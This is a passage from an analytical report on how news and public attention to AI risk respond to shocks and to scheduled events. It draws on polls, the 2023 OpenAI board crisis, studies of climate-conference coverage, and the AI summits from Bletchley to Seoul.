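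Extinction is a small subject even in news about the harms of AI. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) sorted such articles by region and found existential risks in 6.7 percent of those from North America, compared with 50.9 percent for societal risks. In Europe, the figure for existential risks was 9.0 percent.

The searches that followed the suicides are the best evidence in this material for the shock view. The deaths were unscheduled, revealed harm, and had identifiable victims with families. The statement was also unannounced, but it revealed no harm and had no such victims. However, a parent who searches for "AI regulation" after such a death presumably wants protection for teenagers who use chatbots, which is a different goal from a treaty on superintelligence. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that laws passed to protect teenagers, such as compulsory testing before release,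 will also help address superintelligence. They admit that campaigns could equally produce little more than age limits.

### Agreement without much worry

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, showed the statement to 2,407 American adults on 2 and 3 June 2023, days after its release. After weighting the answers to match the population, it estimated that 59 percent of Americans agreed with the statement and 26 percent disagreed. A follow-up, Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, examined the reasons dissenters gave. About 23 percent of the dissenters rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, and many others thought different threats were more urgent.

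Daily worry about AI had barely changed. In June, 68 percent of adults worried "only a little bit" or not at all, compared with 71 percent in Rethink Priorities' 14 April poll of 2,444 adults. A randomly chosen June respondent had a 52 percent chance of being more worried than a randomly chosen April respondent, where 50 percent would mean no difference. The statement may not have caused even this small shift, since Hinton had left Google in early May to warn about AI and Altman had testified before the Senate on 16 May.

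People could have noticed the statement without the poll showing it, because the poll measured concern and a majority may have been uneasy already. The Center's press release cites an earlier poll in which 61 percent of Americans said that AI threatens humanity's future. The statement gave such people something to agree with, but few of them began worrying about the threat in their daily lives.

Experiments with single news items found much larger effects. In April 2023, before the statement, the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that campaigns on existential risks, surveyed 350 Americans recruited online, in seven groups of 50. Each group read or watched one item about extinction from AI and answered the same questions before and after. Participants named three events that could cause human extinction within a century, estimated how likely AI was to cause it, and rated their concern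 from 0 to 10.

| News item | Share more aware of AI as a possible cause | Rise in mean estimated likelihood (points) | Rise in mean concern (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Economist* | 52% | about 8 | 1.5 |
| CNN | 48% | 9 | 1.5 |
| CNBC | 48% | 9 | 1.3 |
| *Time*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky | 48% | 11 | 1.3 |
| *Time*, by Otto Barten and Roman Yampolskiy | – | about 4 | 1.3 |
| Fox News, article | about 30% | about 4 | 0.9 |
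| Fox News, video | about 30% | about 8 | 0.7 |

The Observatory thinks trusted outlets persuade better, since more than 80 percent of participants trusted the first four items' publishers to some degree and fewer than two thirds trusted Fox News. With 50 people in a group, however, the gap between *The Economist* and CNN amounts to two people. A larger problem is that the Observatory reports no control group. Participants named three causes of extinction, read an article about AI, and then named three causes again, so they could easily guess which answer the researcher hoped for. They were not surveyed again later, so it is unclear from the results whether the concern lasted even a few days.

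The answers people gave *before* seeing an item are more informative. In the Observatory's first round, in December 2022, about 6.9 percent of participants mentioned AI unprompted as a possible cause of extinction. In April 2023 the figure was 12.3 percent, a rise of 78 percent (the Observatory gives it as 178). The researchers attribute the rise to the coverage that followed ChatGPT's release.

These results are consistent with Rethink Priorities' flat polls if few people read any one item closely. If an article raises its readers' concern by 1.3 points and one adult in ten reads it, average concern across the country rises by 0.13 points. An ordinary poll would miss an increase that small, and the increase may disappear by the following month.

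People who worry about extinction may also not act on that worry. In October 2025 Trippenbach and colleagues showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages about AI, drawn from 18, and asked which would make them most and least likely to do something such as sign a petition. Messages about jobs did best overall, closely followed by children's safety, and messages about extinction did worst. Because the method forces a choice, a low score shows only that other messages were stronger, and the extinction messages may still have had an effect. The researchers suggest that people avoid reminders of death and cannot relate a takeover by machines to anything in their own lives. That is plausible, but they took the psychology from other fields and have not tested it on AI.

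### Whether such a statement can be repeated

If a statement can bring a burst of attention without an accident, campaigners might hope to publish one every year. The extinction statement was itself a repeat of sorts. It came two months after the pause letter and, in the judgement of Trippenbach and colleagues, outdid it. Its advantages over the letter were that it demanded nothing specific, so more people could sign, and that its signatories included the heads of the companies a pause would have stopped.

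Later statements could not repeat the novelty of the leading companies' heads admitting this fear for the first time. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Hinton and Bengio signed again, and the novelty this time was the range of other signatories, from Prince Harry to the political strategist Steve Bannon. The chief executives who had signed in 2023 did not sign, which is unsurprising because the ban would have prohibited much of what their companies were trying to build.

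Trippenbach and colleagues finished their paper on 10 November 2025, nearly three weeks after the superintelligence statement, and still ranked the 2023 statement first. This is only slight evidence against the newer statement, because their search data end in September, before it was released. A fair comparison would measure both statements in the same index, with the same search terms and the same number of weeks for each.

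The effect of "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter of July 2026, on public attention is harder to judge. The letter came out in the summer of the AI agent incidents, when the press had other reasons to write about the dangers of AI. The incidents could account for most of any rise in attention after the letter, or they may have drawn attention away from it if there was no rise.

Warnings may not lose their effect simply through repetition. Jacob Coxon's resignation post of September 2026 reached far more people than Jan Leike's almost identical one of 2024. Repetition probably matters less than what has happened since the last warning and whether someone new is giving it. Organisers can choose a statement's date and recruit its signatories, but they cannot control what happens in the months before it. On this reading, the 2023 statement is only a partial exception to the view that shocks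 drive attention, because although no accident prompted it, ChatGPT had been released six months earlier.

### Five days at OpenAI

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board announced that Altman was leaving because he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" (AllSides, *Here are the latest twists in the OpenAI shakeup*, 2023). The board named Mira Murati, the technology chief, as his interim replacement. Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion, learned of the decision just before it was announced. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, resigned the same day.

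Over the weekend investors and staff pressed for Altman's return, but the board appointed another interim chief, Emmett Shear. On Monday Microsoft said it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new research unit. More than 700 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. By Wednesday 22 November Altman had his job back, and three of the directors who had dismissed him were off the board.

The board never said publicly what Altman had been less than candid about. CJR's *What the chaos at OpenAI says about the future of the industry* (2023) reviews the explanations that reporters offered. Reuters cited anonymous sources on a research advance called Q*, which could apparently do basic mathematics and which some observers considered a step towards artificial general intelligence. Other sources soon played down its importance. The *New York Times* and others described a quarrel between Altman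 and Helen Toner, a director who had co-written a paper that he considered too favourable to Anthropic, a competitor. Reporters saw the quarrel as part of a division between people who wanted to develop AI quickly and people who feared the consequences.

Altman's removal could have been a focusing event for AI risk, because a non-profit board with a formal duty to humanity rather than shareholders had dismissed the most famous executive in AI. But the board published no evidence of a danger, so outsiders lacked the visible failure that Birkland's mechanism requires. When Shear became interim CEO, he wrote that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. Advocates of regulation could cite the episode as evidence of bad management at OpenAI, but not of a danger from AI.

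The shock may even have hurt the cautious side. In Birkland's cases, an event embarrasses those in charge and gives their critics an opportunity. At OpenAI, the people most associated with caution had caused the event, and they looked incompetent. CJR concluded that those in favour of accelerating research had won. The technology analyst Benedict Evans, quoted by CJR, thought that an attempt to slow AI down would speed it up. He added that a half-baked coup by three people might matter more than six months of government forums on AI. Evans was writing about consequences, though, and an event can greatly affect a company without the public learning anything about risk from it.

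### What the crisis coverage was about

Altman's dismissal set off the year's largest burst of American cable news coverage of him or OpenAI, according to The GDELT Project's *Tracking Media Coverage Of OpenAI On TV News Over The Past Year*. GDELT, which monitors news media around the world, also found that business channels covered them more than general news channels did over the year, although CNN mentioned them about as often as Fox Business. On 13 April 2024, less than five months after the dismissal, GDELT's *OpenAI Has Faded From Television News* reported that the company had largely disappeared from television news.

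These counts record only how often broadcasters mentioned a name, so they cannot show how much of the coverage concerned AI risk rather than personalities, investors or corporate control. Business channels led the counts, which hints that OpenAI was mainly a business story, but that lead is for the whole year, not those five days.

Early coverage of the crisis mentioned safety alongside other subjects from the first evening, mostly to explain why one group of people had turned on another. The Information's *OpenAI’s PR Challenge* appears on a page with briefings from that evening, including one on a split over AI "safety" among the company's leaders and others on a staff meeting and the board firing Altman only minutes before it told the public. Slashdot's *What Exactly Happened At OpenAI?* relays reporting by the journalist Kara Swisher, who called the affair a "badly managed coup". Her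 sources described a conflict between Altman's pursuit of profit and speed and a non-profit side that wanted more safety and caution.

This makes the share hard to measure even with access to every article. A search for "OpenAI" and "safety" would return thousands of articles that mention safety only as a faction's motive. Such an article might report that Toner worried about AI and that Altman was annoyed with her, without explaining how an AI system might cause a catastrophe. A useful count would need people to read a sample and record whether each article describes a danger, much as Bruinsma and colleagues classified Swedish opinion pieces by their core argument. Three coders and a few hundred articles from the week of the crisis would probably be enough.

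### November's two events compared

The Bletchley summit, which Altman attended, took place two weeks before the crisis. American television mentioned OpenAI and Altman less during the summit than during the crisis. This comparison understates coverage of the summit, because GDELT's count would miss any report from Bletchley that mentioned neither.

Journalists could hardly cover the summit without mentioning risk. AllSides, a site that compares the political leanings of news outlets, cites two *Guardian* headlines from the period. One described Sunak as racing to tighten rules "amid fears of existential risk". The other was a question about what his summit was for and whether it was necessary. Both are unflattering to Sunak, but a reader of either would have learned something about why governments were worried.

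Couaran and colleagues' index also provides more support for the summit's influence than for the board crisis's, though with large reservations. Risk-and-safety framing jumped from 0.41 in September 2023 to 1.63 in October, its highest value in 44 months, and then fell to 1.04 in November and 0.85 in December. The peak came before Altman's dismissal, so the dismissal cannot have caused it. October included the run-up to the summit and, on the 30th, President Biden's executive order on AI. If those events caused the peak, scheduled events produced the most risk-focused month on record. But the index reached 1.52 in January 2024, when no summit was near, so something else can evidently raise it almost as high. The collection also excludes articles about the boardroom that did not touch on governance, so it omits much of the crisis coverage.

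Trippenbach and colleagues found that the Bletchley summit had little effect on searches for "AI extinction". They also describe no peak during the OpenAI board crisis later that month, although millions of people were presumably looking up Altman. By this measure, both events drew less attention to extinction risk than the one-sentence statement in May.

The crisis could still have brought more total attention to AI risk than the summit. If nine in ten articles about the summit dealt with the dangers of AI, and one in ten about the crisis did, the crisis would have needed more than nine times as many articles to produce more coverage of risk. It may well have had that many, since it lasted five days with new developments almost every evening, though most people who followed it learned mainly about Microsoft, Altman and the board.

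## The case that a calendar can sustain an issue, tested on climate change

A disaster can put an issue on front pages, but disasters don't come on a schedule. Those who favour a regular calendar argue that events with known dates, such as annual government conferences, bring journalists, leaders and campaigners back to an issue even in years when nothing goes wrong, so it never leaves the news for long.

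Climate change is the best test of this argument. The countries that joined the UN's 1992 climate convention have held a conference almost every year since 1995, usually for two weeks in November or December. Researchers have counted the articles that newspapers in more than two dozen countries published around the time of these conferences.

### Why known dates attract coverage

An editor who knows a date months ahead can book a reporter's travel, commission background articles and hold a long investigation until that week. Schmidt, Ivanova and Schäfer (2013), in *Media Attention for Climate Change around the World*, compared 37 newspapers in 27 countries and found that coverage peaked during the UN climate conferences. They attribute the peaks to the high stakes of the negotiations and the prominent politicians who attend, and add that campaign groups concentrate much of their effort on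 the same weeks. Each group gives the others a reason to come, since ministers prefer to announce policies where they will get press coverage, and their announcements draw more reporters.

A conference also changes how journalists work. Wozniak, Wessler and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Event-Centered Nature of Global Public Spheres* that reporters from around the world spend two weeks side by side, surrounded by campaigners and officials. Some of the same researchers had earlier interviewed people at four conferences and concluded that journalists and environmental groups produced the event's message together. After a conference, governments have to turn an agreement into domestic policy, which gives reporters more to write about. Refusal can also increase coverage, as it did, especially in American newspapers, when the United States announced in 2017 that it would leave the Paris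 climate agreement.

On this account, a conference should cause a spike in coverage and also prompt articles on other aspects of climate change. Coverage in ordinary weeks should end up higher than it would have been without the conferences.

### Nine German newspapers over 32 years

The most thorough test is a 2024 study by Jakob Lochner, Annika Stechemesser and Leonie Wenz, which Lochner describes in *Protests spark media attention about climate change*. They collected 8,664,773 articles that nine German newspapers and news magazines published between 1990 and 2021, and counted the 90,515 that contained at least one climate keyword as climate articles. An article that mentions climate change only in its last sentence therefore counts as much as one devoted to it.

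For each newspaper and each week, they calculated the share of articles that mention climate change. It averages 1.56 percent and ranges from 0.66 percent at the *Hamburger Abendblatt* to 2.79 percent at *Die Zeit*. (Dividing the two totals gives only 1.04 percent, presumably because the titles that publish the most articles write less about the climate.)

They then listed the weeks in which seven kinds of event took place: UN climate conferences, summits of the G7 or G8 group of rich countries, new German climate laws, reports by the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), climate protests, extreme rainfall in Germany, and heat waves in Germany. For the two kinds of weather event, they kept only the quarter that affected the most people, which left 14 weeks of extreme rainfall and 29 weeks of heat.

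To separate the effects, they used a distributed-lag regression with fixed effects. In slightly condensed notation it is

*A*(*j*, *w*) = Σ*ₖ* Σ*ₗ* *β*(*k*, *l*) · *E*(*k*, *w* − *l*) + *X*(*w*) + *T*(*j*, *w*) + *η*(*y*) + *ν*(*j*) + *ε*(*j*, *w*),

where *k* runs over the seven kinds of event and *l* runs from −3 to 5.

- *A*(*j*, *w*) is the percentage of newspaper *j*'s articles in week *w* that mention climate change.
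- *E*(*k*, *w* − *l*) is 1 if an event of kind *k* began *l* weeks before week *w*, and 0 otherwise. A negative *l* means that the event is still to come, which allows the model to pick up previews. (The published equation has *w* + *l*, but the text counts positive values of *l* as weeks after the event.)
- *β*(*k*, *l*) is the result of interest, the number of percentage points by which an event of kind *k* changes coverage *l* weeks later. Spreading the effect over several weeks in this way is what makes the model a distributed-lag one.
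- *X*(*w*) stands for other events that could distort the estimates, each with a coefficient of its own. They include elections, Nobel prizes for climate work, and storms, floods and heat waves abroad.
- *T*(*j*, *w*) is a smooth curve for each newspaper, a polynomial of the fourth degree, which follows slow rises and falls over the 32 years.
- *η*(*y*) is a separate level for each calendar year, the same for all newspapers. It absorbs anything that affects a whole year, such as a pandemic.
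- *ν*(*j*) is a fixed level for each newspaper, because *Die Zeit* always writes more about the climate than the *Hamburger Abendblatt*.
- *ε*(*j*, *w*) is whatever remains unexplained.

In effect, the regression compares the weeks around a conference with other weeks of the same year in the same newspaper, after allowing for the trend and other events. The table gives the results in percentage points. The total is the sum of the effects over the consecutive weeks in which they were statistically significant.

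| Event | Effect in the week of the event | Total effect | Weeks with an effect | Attention ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN climate conference | 0.80 | 2.6 | 5 | 1.03 |
| IPCC publication | 0.61 | 1.1 | 2 | 1.31 |
| Extreme rainfall | – | 0.88 | 2 | 0.62 |
| New climate law | 0.14 | 0.53 | 4 | 1.73 |
| Climate protest | 0.17 | 0.49 | 4 | 3.34 |
| G7 or G8 summit | 0.27 | – | 1 | 0.17 |
| Heat wave | 0.23 | 0.23 | 1 | 0.18 |

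A climate conference adds about three times as much coverage as a week of extreme rainfall and more than ten times as much as a heat wave, although heat waves kill more people in Germany than any other extreme weather. Coverage starts to rise in the week before a conference, peaks during its two weeks and remains higher for two weeks afterwards. The early rise is an advantage of scheduled events, since newspapers cannot preview a flood without knowing when it will happen.

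Conferences are also more frequent, at about one a year, compared with 14 weeks of extreme rainfall and 29 of extreme heat in 32 years. Multiplying each effect by its frequency gives about 2.6 percentage points a year for conferences, 0.4 for rainfall and 0.2 for heat. Conferences therefore added more than four times as much climate coverage to German newspapers as the two kinds of weather combined.

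### How far to trust the ranking

The researchers tried several thresholds for what counts as extreme weather and chose the ones with the strongest and most significant effects on coverage. If anything, this should overstate the effect of weather, which makes the scheduled events' lead over it more convincing.

Other choices favour the conferences. Because the totals include only statistically significant weeks, a small effect is more likely to count for a common event than for a rare one, whose effect is harder to estimate. The margins of error are also probably too narrow, because the study treats the nine newspapers as largely separate evidence even though the same floods and competing news affect them all at once. For rainfall, there are 14 observations in total, not 14 for each newspaper.

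The comparison is also between a typical conference and a typical episode of severe weather. People who believe that shocks drive attention have in mind disasters like the floods of July 2021, which devastated whole towns in western Germany, rather than every downpour. An average over 14 weeks could easily hide one event that drew more attention than any conference. The researchers reran the analysis without individual events and found consistent results, which shows that the average effect of rainfall does not depend on a single catastrophe, but not how much attention the largest one received.

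With these reservations, the ranking seems sound. Conferences lead by a wide margin, and their lead held with different keywords, numbers of lags and seasonal controls.

### Whether the attention spreads

The last column of the table shows how far attention spreads beyond the event. Lochner and colleagues introduced the attention ratio for this study and calculated it only for the week of the event. They counted articles about heat, for example, in a separate regression, whether or not the articles mentioned the climate.

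A ratio of 0.18 means that a heat wave adds about 18 climate articles for every 100 articles about heat. The researchers suggest that reporters describe the consequences of the weather rather than its causes, and may be unsure whether climate change caused a particular event. The ratio for extreme rainfall is higher, at 0.62, and might be higher still if it covered the following week, when rainfall has its largest effect on climate coverage.

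Conferences have a ratio of 1.03, which gives little support to the calendar view. Nearly every article about a climate conference mentions climate change, so the ratio would be about 1 even if the conference prompted no other articles. Newspapers evidently cover the conference thoroughly but write little else about the climate because of it. IPCC reports prompt somewhat more additional coverage, about 31 other climate articles for every 100 about the report.

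Protests appear to spread attention best, but there are reasons to doubt their ratio of 3.34. Protests added only about 0.05 percentage points of coverage about themselves (the effect of 0.17 divided by the ratio), or 5 articles in 10,000. An article counted as protest coverage only if it named a campaign group and contained both a word for protest and a word for the climate. A report on thousands of pupils marching for the climate that named no group would therefore count as coverage beyond the protest and push the ratio up. Campaigners also tend to choose days when the climate is already in the news.

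The G7 and G8 summits show that a regular schedule is not enough to draw much attention to climate change. Heads of government attend them, but the climate is one subject among many, and the summits have the lowest ratio in the table. In the 1990s they reduced climate coverage by 0.18 percentage points in the week of the summit, probably because other subjects took up the space. By the last decade of the study they increased it by 0.79 points.

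The best evidence that a calendar can sustain attention comes from the same split by decade. Between 1992 and 2001, UN climate conferences were the only one of the seven kinds of event to have a statistically significant positive effect on climate coverage. Newspapers published plenty of articles about extreme rainfall in that decade, but their climate coverage seems to have fallen while they did so. Heat waves had no detectable effect on climate coverage until the decade from 2012. Lochner and colleagues note that this change coincided with a large increase, starting around 2014, in studies of how far climate change had made particular extremes more likely or more severe. In the first decade, the conferences brought attention to climate change when disasters did not, because few reporters connected the disasters with it.

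The effect of a conference in its opening week was 0.56 percentage points in the first decade, 0.51 in the second and 1.4 in the third. Journalists had clearly not tired of the conferences by 2021. But the effects of other events also grew, so the increase may come from greater general interest in the climate rather than from holding the conferences every year.

### One conference in a year of news

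An event can top such a ranking and still account for little of what people read. At the average coverage of 1.56 percent, a newspaper that prints 1,000 articles a week would run about 811 on climate change in a year (15.6 × 52). A conference adds the equivalent of 2.6 percent of one week's articles, or 26 articles, which is about 3 percent of the year's total.

If the ordinary level of coverage rose by 0.05 percentage points, from 1.56 to 1.61 percent, the extra coverage over a year would equal that from one conference (0.05 × 52 weeks = 2.6). If a calendar can sustain an issue, it presumably does so through small, lasting rises like this.

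The German study cannot detect small, permanent increases in coverage. If every conference permanently raised coverage by 0.05 points, the baseline would be 1.3 points higher after 26 conferences, which is a very large change for an issue that averages 1.56 percent. But each rise would come in November or December, and from January the regression would count it as part of the new year's own level, *η*(*y*). The smooth trend, *T*(*j*, *w*), would absorb some of it too. Only the few weeks left in December could reveal the effect, and 0.05 points is less than half the estimate's margin of error. The published results would therefore look almost the same if conferences had no lasting effect.

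Dropping the controls would not help, because growth in coverage from other causes would then be counted as an effect of the conferences. A few years without a conference would be more useful, but 2020 is the only one since 1995. The pandemic delayed that year's conference by a year and also dominated the news, so coverage in 2020 cannot show how much the conference would have added.

The same controls hide any lasting effect of floods and heat waves. The study does establish that a conference reliably brings a burst of attention lasting about five weeks, longer than the burst from any other event it measured.

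### Conferences in other countries

The bursts, at least, also occur outside Germany. In *Climate change coverage*, Schäfer, Ivanova and Schmidt (2013) summarise a study of two leading newspapers in each of three countries, Australia, Germany and India, from 1996 to 2010. The study tested how coverage was influenced by the weather, political events, campaign groups, scientific publications, film premieres and concerts. UN summits and the activities of large environmental groups such as Greenpeace strongly increased coverage in all three countries.

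Storms, floods and rising temperatures had no systematic effect on climate coverage in Australia or India. Floods did have one in Germany, but Schäfer and colleagues think this was mostly due to the "flood of the century" of 2002. IPCC reports affected coverage only in Germany, and other scientific publications had no effect in any of the three countries.

These results give disasters a smaller role than Lochner's do, and the methods probably explain part of the difference. The full paper, *What Drives Media Attention for Climate Change* (2014), uses monthly figures, which can easily hide a burst of one or two weeks. Its data also stop in 2010, before heat waves began to affect climate coverage in Germany. And if a campaign group such as Greenpeace saves its largest actions for the weeks of a conference, monthly figures can hardly separate its effect from the conference's.

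Neither study measures whether coverage stays higher in the long run, but Wozniak and colleagues tried to. They collected 19,593 articles published between July 2012 and December 2019 in two newspapers each from Germany, India, South Africa and the United States, excluding articles that mention the climate only in passing. Their regression measures bursts with a variable that equals 1 only in the weeks of a conference, and lasting change with a variable that switches from 0 to 1 at the Paris conference of late 2015 and stays there. The weekly averages in the table are calculated from their totals.

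| Country | Average articles a week | Extra articles in a conference week | Lasting change in the weekly level after Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 8.7 | 12.7 | −1.4 (not significant) |
| India | 21.6 | 13.5 | 11.4 |
| South Africa | 1.8 | 2.0 | −0.4 (not significant) |
| United States | 18.0 | 10.7 | 2.5 |

Coverage rises sharply in conference weeks in all four countries, and in Germany and South Africa it roughly doubles or more. But in a year with two conference weeks, the extra articles make up only about 2 to 6 percent of the year's total, close to the 3 percent from the larger German study. After each conference, coverage soon returned to its earlier pattern.

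In India, the lasting increase of 11.4 articles a week adds up to nearly 600 a year, compared with 27 from the conference weeks. If the Paris conference caused even a twentieth of that increase, its lasting effect was larger than its short-term effect.

It is uncertain whether Paris caused any of the increase. The second variable covers everything that happened between December 2015 and the end of 2019, including the American withdrawal, so it cannot isolate the effect of Paris. Wozniak and colleagues warn that such associations do not prove a cause. There was also no increase in Germany or South Africa, where newspapers covered the same conference and agreement, which is evidence against Paris as the cause. A supporter of the calendar view could answer that the agreement placed greater demands on some governments than on others, but that would mean the policy caused the increase and the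 conference was only the occasion for it.

The researchers suspect that conferences happen too rarely to sustain a debate and have no story that moves people. They compared the conferences with Fridays for Future, the weekly school strikes that Greta Thunberg began in Sweden in August 2018, which had a sympathetic heroine. After the strikes began, weekly coverage rose by 3.4 articles in Germany, 2.9 in the United States and 1.5 in South Africa, with no detectable rise in India. The strikes began as one girl's protest outside parliament, so neither a summit nor a disaster explains them well. Here too, the estimates include the effects of everything else that happened at the time, including extreme weather.

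During conferences, newspapers' climate articles also mentioned a smaller range of countries than usual, probably because reporters concentrated on the great powers in the negotiations. Puerto Rico, which had suffered most from extreme weather on the index the researchers used, appeared 114 times in seven and a half years, less than one hundredth as often as the United States.

### Coverage rose and fell while the conferences continued

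If annual conferences sustained attention by themselves, coverage should have grown or at least held steady from year to year. According to Schmidt and colleagues, climate change accounted for about 0.2 percent of newspaper articles or less in most of the 27 countries during the 1990s, even though the 1997 Kyoto conference produced a treaty. Coverage in most countries jumped at the end of 2006 and stayed much higher until the end of 2009.

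By that time the conferences had been running for more than ten years, so regular meetings do not explain why attention jumped when it did. Schmidt and colleagues connect the jump with Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth*, a British government review of the economics of climate change, a major IPCC report and a wave of national climate laws. All of these were planned and none was a disaster, so the jump is also a problem for the strict version of the shock view. Attention reached a new level through planned events, but it took several different ones close together, and the annual conference was only part of the background.

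A scheduled event can also disappoint. The Copenhagen conference of December 2009 coincided with one of the highest peaks in the data, and coverage appears to have declined afterwards. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that the meagre result frustrated journalists and campaigners, while the financial crisis occupied politicians. In *Climate change in news media across the globe* (2021), Hase, Mahl and colleagues studied ten countries from 2006 to 2018 and found that attention was considerable but no longer increasing.

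Another rise followed in Germany, where public television carried more climate coverage from 2018, according to a University of Hamburg study described in Clean Energy Wire's *German TV increases climate coverage*. The researchers attributed the increase to the combination of the student strikes, the annual conferences and severe summer droughts.

That rise did not last either, at least online. The University of Hamburg tracks six leading German news sites, where climate change accounted for an average of 2.3 percent of articles in 2019, the record year. Climate Matters' *German media* (2026) reports a share of 0.9 percent for the first quarter of 2026, a fall of about 60 percent. The share rose to 1.1 percent in the second quarter, according to a later Climate Matters note. The Media and Climate Change Observatory (2026) counted 31 percent less newspaper coverage worldwide in February 2026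 than in February 2025.

A conference took place every year from 2021 to 2025. The German comparison is slightly unfair, because it sets a first quarter, which never includes a conference, against the 2019 average, which does. But if a conference accounts for about 3 percent of a year's coverage, its absence can explain only a small part of a 60 percent fall.

One remaining argument for the calendar is that coverage would have fallen further without it. At 0.9 percent, coverage is still several times its 1990s level, as Downs would have expected, although the two figures come from different outlets and search terms. But climate ministries, emissions laws and specialist reporters have also lasted, and they produce news year-round. No available data can separate their contribution from that of the conferences.

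### How far the comparison with AI holds

The practical reasons for covering a scheduled event apply to AI as much as to climate change. Editors can plan for an AI summit, heads of government attend, and researchers and companies can save their announcements for that week. A well-attended summit on the dangers of AI would very likely produce a burst of articles. Past climate coverage suggests that the burst would last weeks rather than months.

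UN climate conferences have a very different legal basis from AI summits. They bring together countries that have joined a treaty, and their decisions can lead to years of argument at home about who should pay. Schmidt and colleagues found that climate change took up 0.91 percent of articles in countries with emission targets under the Kyoto treaty and 0.62 percent in countries without them. The targets may not explain the whole gap, because countries with targets are also richer on average and their newspapers can afford more specialist reporters. Still, among countries with targets, coverage was higher where the economy depended more on fossil fuels, which suggests that newspapers respond to a fight over costs. The AI summits have so far asked governments for declarations rather than binding limits, which leaves much less to fight about.

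The AI summits also have no fixed season. The South Korean meeting came about six months after the British one, and the French meeting about nine months after that, whereas climate reporters know to expect their conference at the end of the year. Changes of topic are even more important. Climate conferences are always about the climate, but the Paris AI summit was not mainly about safety. An AI summit with a broad agenda could come to resemble the G7, which drew climate coverage away from the climate in the 1990s.

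Climate conferences have also had decades to build an audience. Their effect on coverage stayed at about half a percentage point for twenty years before it nearly tripled. Over that period the IPCC established a scientific consensus that most climate reporters now accept, according to research Wozniak and colleagues cite. AI researchers still disagree about how serious the largest risks are. If a calendar of AI events takes twenty years to develop in the same way, many who want one would consider that too late.

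Disasters may also draw more attention to AI risk than they have to climate change. A reporter can describe a heat wave without mentioning climate change, because a single hot week doesn't prove anything about its cause. A reporter covering an attack by an AI system has to mention AI, but can still leave out the wider risk and treat the attack as an ordinary computer crime, just as German newspapers once treated floods as ordinary bad weather. Even so, an AI attack is much easier to connect to AI risk than a heat wave is to climate change, so the low attention ratios for rainfall and heat probably understate how much attention a serious AI accident would bring to AI risk.

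## What AI summits and safety reports have achieved as a calendar

AI's nearest equivalent to the annual climate conference is a series of government summits that began at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Seoul, Paris and New Delhi hosted the next three. Geneva will host the next in June 2027, and the United Arab Emirates is due to host in 2028. The table shows the number of weeks from the start of each summit to the start of the next.

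| Summit | Official title | Weeks since the previous summit | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 1–2 November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | – | Bletchley Declaration; statement on safety testing |
| Seoul, 21–22 May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | 29 | Seoul Declaration; safety commitments by 16 companies |
| Paris, 10–11 February 2025 | AI Action Summit | 38 | Joint statement, without the United States and Britain |
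| New Delhi, 16–20 February 2026 | AI Impact Summit | 53 | New Delhi Declaration; investment pledges |
| Geneva, 21–22 June 2027 | Geneva AI Summit | 70 | – |

### Safety at Bletchley Park and Seoul

The British government limited the Bletchley summit to the safety of "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, and kept the guest list short. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford policy memo, lists 27 countries and the European Union as guests. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes four groups of risks that delegates discussed: misuse by people outside governments, unexpected capabilities, loss of control over AI systems, and harm to society from bias, unemployment and disinformation. British officials defended the narrow scope by saying that other forums, such as the G7, already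 handled the rest of AI policy or admitted mainly rich countries. Nine of the countries at Bletchley, including China and Nigeria, belonged to none of those forums.

The guests signed the Bletchley Declaration on the first day. According to Connected by Data's *Data Policy Digest* (2023), the declaration first covers the existing uses and harms of AI, then frontier AI. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), a study of how AI executives talk, quotes the signatories as acknowledging that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". On the second day, a smaller group of leaders agreed to a further statement on safety testing of models.

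Much of the press coverage was about politics and personalities. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, attended the first day. In the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, he recalls reports that Washington had "upstaged" the summit by publishing its own AI policy on the eve of the event. Rishi Sunak's public interview with Elon Musk gave satirists plenty of material. One newspaper headline mocked Sunak for telling people not to be alarmist while admitting that AI could be as dangerous as nuclear war. Sarcastic coverage can still draw attention to risk, since people who read that headline learned that a prime minister had compared AI with nuclear war.

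The burst did not last long. On 15 November, two weeks after the summit opened, Margetts (2023) wrote in *Professor Helen Margetts shares her insights on the AI Safety Summit* that the "media frenzy" was subsiding. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman two days later. Margetts was giving one attendee's impression, but it fits the pattern for climate conferences, after which coverage stays high for about two weeks.

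The Seoul summit attracted less interest than Bletchley even before it opened. In late April 2024, IAPP's *Second global AI Safety Summit drawing less global interest* (2024) relayed a Reuters report that Canada and the Netherlands had declined their invitations. Velasco and colleagues count the same 28 guests as at Bletchley, so both countries apparently took part in the end. South Korea and Britain organised the summit together, and the leaders met online. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, notes that the Seoul Declaration called for innovation and inclusivity as well as safety, and that China did not sign it.

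The Seoul summit did not get much publicity, but it produced the most specific promises of the series. Sixteen developers, including OpenAI, Google and the Chinese company Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, lists their promises to have testers attack their models in search of weaknesses, to protect the models from theft, and to publish their plans for severe risks before the Paris summit. Governments also agreed to define thresholds of risk and decide how to respond to each, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025).

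### Action in Paris and impact in New Delhi

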